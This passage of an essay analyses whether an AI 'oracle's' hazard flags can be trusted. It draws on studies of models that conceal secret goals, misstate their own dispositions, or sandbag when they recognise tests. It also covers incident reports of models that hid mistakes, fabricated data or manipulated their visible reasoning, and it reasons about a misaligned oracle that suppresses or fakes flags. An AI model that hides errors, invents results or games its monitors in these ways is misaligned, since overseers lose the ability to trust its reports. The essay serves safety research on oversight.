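If a model can recognise its own lies, people might train it to admit them. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half, the model answers a school-level question wrongly, then admits it when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other half, it answers correctly and confirms the answer when asked.

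They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, they told it to book a group of visitors' flights only on American Airlines, although other airlines were far cheaper, and to keep that goal confidential. When they asked whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied it, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it. On the F1 score, which is 1 when a test catches every case without false alarms, questioning scored 0 before the training and 0.98 after it. The retrained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task.

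The training seems to work only if the model also learns to give the wrong answers. Li and colleagues tried a version trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already in the conversation. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Their explanation is that learning to answer falsely also makes a model less truthful about its answers, so training on the admissions has more to correct. Training an oracle to lie so that it learns to admit lying would be strange, though the retrained GPT-4.1 did no worse on three hard tests of knowledge and reasoning as long as it reasoned step by step.

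In another experiment directly relevant to training an oracle, researchers found questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten tries. It gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, which suggests it believed that answer. They trained one copy of the model to call that answer true and another to call it false. The first copy, whose reports matched its apparent beliefs, became substantially more honest about hidden goals. The second copy, whose reports were correct but contradicted those beliefs, got only a small part of this benefit.

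This is a problem for anyone who trains an oracle on hazards that people don't understand. Reviewers would mark the weevil powder as harmless, so an oracle that knew about the kidney disease would have to lie to get a good score. Enough examples like that might make it less honest in general. It would be better to leave doubtful cases out of the training data, even though people most want help with those.

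Questions about harm worked worst in the tests, partly because some of the secret goals, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful or unsafe. An oracle might therefore admit more if asked for a particular fact, such as how many people will fall ill, than if asked whether its answer was dangerous.

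The main weakness of the study is that the secret goals came from the model's instructions. To admit one, the model had to disobey an order to keep it secret, and the training had made it more disobedient generally. On a separate test, it followed its developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this disobedience is the main reason for the admissions, but they acknowledge that the results might differ for a goal picked up in training. The model also has to be able to describe a goal to admit it.

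### Do models do what they say they will?

People could ask an oracle whether it always flags hazards, but even a sincere "yes" would be weak evidence if the oracle couldn't predict its own behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to act in specific tasks, then gave them those tasks. The tasks tested risk-taking, giving in to other people's opinions, honesty about confidence, and unconscious bias.

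On the first three, models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's stated intentions predict their behaviour about as well. On bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that said more firmly that they meant to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers.

These results came from single conversations, in which the model could see its questionnaire answers while it did the task and may have acted to match them. When the researchers used separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior disappeared for giving in to others' opinions, held for bias and partly held for honesty. An oracle's assurance that it flags every hazard is therefore weak evidence about what it will do in a later conversation.

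Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found an even wider gap between how 25 models rated themselves and the advice they gave on everyday dilemmas. Every model rated itself in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas where people were divided.

Such mismatches aren't necessarily lies, since a model may not know its own habits accurately. A hazard flag is also a different kind of claim, because it describes the answer rather than the oracle. The studies therefore give more reason to distrust an oracle's general promises about its behavior than its warning about a particular answer.

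### Hidden mistakes and recognised tests

In most of these experiments, the experimenters gave the model a reason to lie. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, by contrast came with six reports of behaviour nobody asked for. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and make up missing data. They appeared in about 2% of the model's internal summaries, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* describes another model that couldn't find the figures a user wanted, so it invented some and presented them as fact.

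The six cases show that a model can start hiding its errors without being told to, as the oracle with the explosive fertiliser would. OpenAI warns that the cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

The newer GPT-6 Astra wrote far fewer notes of this kind. That may be real progress, and OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra is also much harder to monitor, by OpenAI's own account, and can manipulate the reasoning that people see to hide incriminating information. The number of notes would also fall if Astra still hid its mistakes but had stopped writing about them.

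Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A misaligned model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or to escape monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from real internal transcripts, and it also monitors models after release so that it doesn't rely on tests alone.

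A model that recognises a test could bias the honesty results in either direction. It might tell the truth because it expects someone to check. It might also lie more freely because it thinks the situation is a game in which nobody will be deceived. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" in their prompts for that reason. This is less of a concern for the censored models, because their developers trained them to hide the same facts from ordinary users.

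### What carries over to a superintelligence

The dishonesty in these studies is more likely than the remedies to carry over to a superintelligent oracle. Developers can train a model to contradict what it knows, and nothing in the results suggests that greater knowledge prevents this. A superintelligent oracle would be as vulnerable to bad training as GPT-4.1 was, and perhaps more so, because its trainers would more often be wrong about what it believed.

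Many of the remedies worked because the models were poor liars. They contradicted themselves when researchers reworded a question, or stopped censoring their answers after a few unrelated questions. A superintelligence that meant to deceive people would give consistent answers. The methods that worked on small censored models also worked on much larger ones, which is mildly encouraging. But developers trained those models to withstand questions from ordinary users, not from researchers with a list of techniques, and none of the models was trying to protect a goal it cared about.

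The researchers could also check the models' answers against the truth, which nobody could do for a hazard that only the oracle understood. A partial substitute would be to test the oracle on a discovery that a few people have made but not published. A laboratory that had privately found out what the mould does could ask the oracle whether the weevil powder is safe. If the oracle said yes, it might be hiding the danger or might not know about it. The laboratory could then ask an innocent question whose answer depends on the same chemistry, such as how to store a related powder. If the oracle advised keeping that powder away from the mould, it would have revealed that it knew about the danger.

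## How much should a flag, or its absence, count?

People may never be sure that an oracle is honest, but they can still work out how much its flags should count by putting numbers on their doubts. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an honest oracle gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 (1%) are hazardous. It flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 safe answers. Of the 194 flagged answers, 95 are hazardous, so a flagged answer has about a 49% chance of being hazardous. The 9,806 unflagged answers include the five hazardous ones it missed, so an unflagged answer has about a 0.05% chance of being hazardous.

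If there is also a 10% chance that the oracle is misaligned and never flags anything, an unflagged answer has about a 0.15% chance of being hazardous. This figure comes from considering ten oracles, nine honest and one misaligned, that each give 10,000 answers. The honest ones leave 88,254 answers unflagged, including 45 hazards. The misaligned one leaves all 10,000 unflagged, including 100 hazards. In total, 145 of the 98,254 unflagged answers are hazardous.

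If the honest oracles had perfect foresight, they would miss no hazards and raise no false alarms, but 100 of the 99,100 unflagged answers, or about 0.10%, would still be hazardous, all from the misaligned oracle. Reducing the chance of misalignment from 10% to 1% would do more, lowering that share to 0.06% with no improvement in foresight.

A misaligned oracle might also write more hazardous answers. If half of its answers were hazardous, 5,045 of the 98,254 unflagged answers (5.1%) would be hazards. Even if the honest oracles had perfect foresight, that share would fall only to 5.0%.

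Because people see few flags, the risk in an unflagged answer is roughly

(1 − *m*) × *h* × (1 − *c*) + *m* × *k*

where *m* is the chance that the oracle is misaligned, *h* is the share of an honest oracle's answers that are hazardous, *c* is the share of those it catches, and *k* is the share of a misaligned oracle's answers that are hazardous. Greater capability raises *c*, which can shrink the first part to nothing. It does nothing to the second part, *m* × *k*, and a more capable misaligned oracle might even raise *k*.

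Whether a risk is low enough depends on the stakes. The last column of this table gives a threshold for the ratio of a hazardous answer's harm to a safe answer's benefit. Above that threshold, people would do better to withhold the answer.

| Answer | Chance that it is hazardous | Most harm worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by an oracle known to be honest | 49% | About equal to the benefit |
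| Unflagged, from an oracle known to be honest | 0.05% | About 2,000 times the benefit |
| Unflagged, with a 10% chance of misalignment | 0.15% | About 680 times |
| The same, with perfect foresight if honest | 0.10% | About 990 times |
| Unflagged, with a 10% chance of misalignment and half of a misaligned oracle's answers hazardous | 5.1% | About 18 times |

The absence of a flag might be enough to approve a recipe for wool dye, but it would not be enough to approve an answer about viruses if a plague would do a million times more harm than a useful answer would do good.

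The 0.15% is also an average of two very different cases. People with a single oracle face either five missed hazards in 10,000 answers if it is aligned or a hundred if it is misaligned, and a misaligned oracle will be misaligned on every question.

The misaligned oracle in the example is clumsy. An honest oracle would flag about one answer in fifty, so after 100 answers without a flag, the chance that the oracle was misaligned would rise from 10% to about 44%. A cleverer misaligned oracle would flag the known poisons but not the weevil powder, and would look just like an honest one.

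### Obeying the flags

The simplest rule is to withhold every flagged answer and release the rest. For every 10,000 answers from the honest oracle, people would release five hazards and lose 99 safe answers. With a misaligned oracle that never flags, they would release all 100 hazards. If the misaligned oracle raised false alarms instead, they would lose whatever it chose to flag, as with the nineteen power stations.

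Bengio and colleagues come closest to defending this rule, since their guardrail withholds answers automatically. But their argument depends on the Predictor having no stake in what people do, so it doesn't support obeying an oracle whose motives are in doubt.

### Treating a flag as a veto

People could still withhold every flagged answer but put the unflagged ones through the same checks they would have faced without an oracle. Under-reporting would then leave people no worse off than if they had never asked for flags. Over-reporting would cause people to withhold as many harmless answers as if they simply obeyed the flags. The drawback is that reviewers would still have to check 9,806 answers out of 10,000.

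The flags would remain informative even if some were malicious. Suppose the misaligned oracle in the example flags 1,000 harmless answers instead of staying silent. The ten oracles would then raise 2,746 flags in total, of which 855 would be correct, so a flagged answer would still have a 31% chance of being hazardous.

Research in software security supports something close to this rule. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models code to check for vulnerabilities, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False notes that a missing safety check was present reduced the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Liu and Gao conclude that developers should verify a tool's guarantees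 before a model relies on them. They tested explicit assurances rather than silence, and the models could check the notes against the code, which is rarely possible with a forecast of harm.

A missing flag may also mean that no check was running. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of alerts. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Most came from the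 company's own staff or from deliberate tests. A manual review of the other 62 found no clearly worrying misuse, apart from a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses. The lack of alerts was therefore no evidence of safety, even though the later review found little sign of misuse.

An oracle could avoid this ambiguity by adding "I checked this and found no hazard" to each unflagged answer. But that would replace silence with an explicit assurance, and the models in Liu and Gao's study accepted such assurances too easily.

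### Using flags to direct attention

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything. Suppose they can read 500 of the 10,000 answers and recognise any hazard they read. Without flags, they would pick answers at random and find about five of the 100 hazards. With the honest oracle, they could read all 194 flagged answers, find 95 hazards and then read 306 unflagged answers chosen at random. With the oracle that never flags, they would again find about five hazards, but this would be strong evidence against the oracle, because an honest one would leave only about one hazard in every 2,000 unflagged answers.

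Radiologists already use flags this way. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 brain scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The software flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which a second radiologist also missed. The researchers couldn't count bleeds that both radiologists and all three programs missed, because they re-examined only 385 scans, leaving out those that all five had read as negative.

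Anthropic uses Claude's verdicts on its own conversations in the same way, to choose which ones to investigate. Under this rule, under-reporting leads reviewers to investigate the wrong answers, while over-reporting wastes their time and can sway their judgement. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that readers' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI's feedback was wrong, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. An oracle that wanted to block a vaccine might therefore succeed by falsely flagging it as hazardous, even if people had the final say.

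### Adding a separate judge

A separate system could judge every answer, whether or not the oracle flagged it. If it caught 80% of the hazards that the oracles in the example leave unflagged, the number of unflagged hazards that get through would fall from 145 to 29 and the risk from 0.15% to about 0.03%, well below the 0.10% that perfect foresight would leave. If the misaligned oracle chose hazards that the judge was likely to miss, and the judge caught only 20% of those, the risk would be about 0.09%. Without the oracles' flags, the judge would leave a risk of about 0.2%, so the flags and the judge work better together.

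The evidence for separating the judge from the author is good. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the same action in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to their own reply. The models tended to rate it as safer and more correct in the follow-up. On a set of programming tasks, AUROC for telling working code from broken code was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 in a follow-up. Telling a model that it had written the work did not by itself cause this leniency.

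A fresh copy of the oracle would therefore avoid one source of under-reporting with little extra effort, but it would share the oracle's motives. A system with different training might not share them, although it would probably know less and would miss the weevil powder. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar approach, in which models grade Claude's responses, with human review as a further check.

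A separate judge can also over-report. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Anthropic had deliberately made its biology classifier very broad, because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It has since rewritten the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, to allow more harmless uses. An oracle that raised false alarms on purpose would be harder to correct, since its makers could not simply edit its motives.

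### Will people rely on silence anyway?

Under the veto rule, reviewers should treat an unflagged answer as if the oracle had never checked it. A sceptic could reply that after a few thousand unflagged answers that seem harmless, reviewers will start to skim and treat the absence of a flag as approval, regardless of the rule.

Studies of labels on AI-generated images support the sceptic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same in Germany, though the effect on unlabelled images was only about a fifth as large as the effect on labelled ones. Explaining the labelling policy may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes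 Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on credibility warnings, in which unmarked items gained credibility even after researchers explained the policy to participants.

Professionals can also rely too much on AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Warnings don't always prevent this. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

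These experiments tested wrong advice rather than missing warnings, on which evidence is harder to find. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, but it could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no prompt, because all participants saw a recommendation before they could correct anything.

Some evidence points the other way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with over-reliance and four without. Over-reliance was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, which suggests that some participants in the other studies had little reason to be careful. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of AI that looks for fractures in children with brittle bones, the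 majority of radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases and were right in 76. In 52 of those cases the software had missed a fracture. Experts can therefore catch what a system does not flag, at least when they examine every image and know what a fracture looks like.

Over-reliance can make flags worse than useless, but only under some assumptions. Suppose reviewers catch half of all hazards when they have no flags. With flags, they withhold every flagged answer but grow careless about the rest, catching only a tenth of the hazards that weren't flagged. If there is a 10% chance that the oracle is misaligned and never flags, about 13 hazards in 10,000 answers get through on average, compared with 50 without flags. But if the misaligned oracle also makes half its answers hazardous, about 454 get through with flags and 295 without. People who fear only that an oracle might stay silent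 should therefore still want its flags, but if they fear it might also plant hazards, they need to keep reviewers alert before adding flags.

One way to do that is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see whether the oracle flagged the answer. Making it easy to disagree also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who has to write a ten-page report to stop an unflagged answer will probably let it through.

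People could also mix unflagged hazardous answers in with the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. These tests would stop reviewers from assuming that an unflagged answer is safe, but reviewers could practise only on hazards that people already understand.
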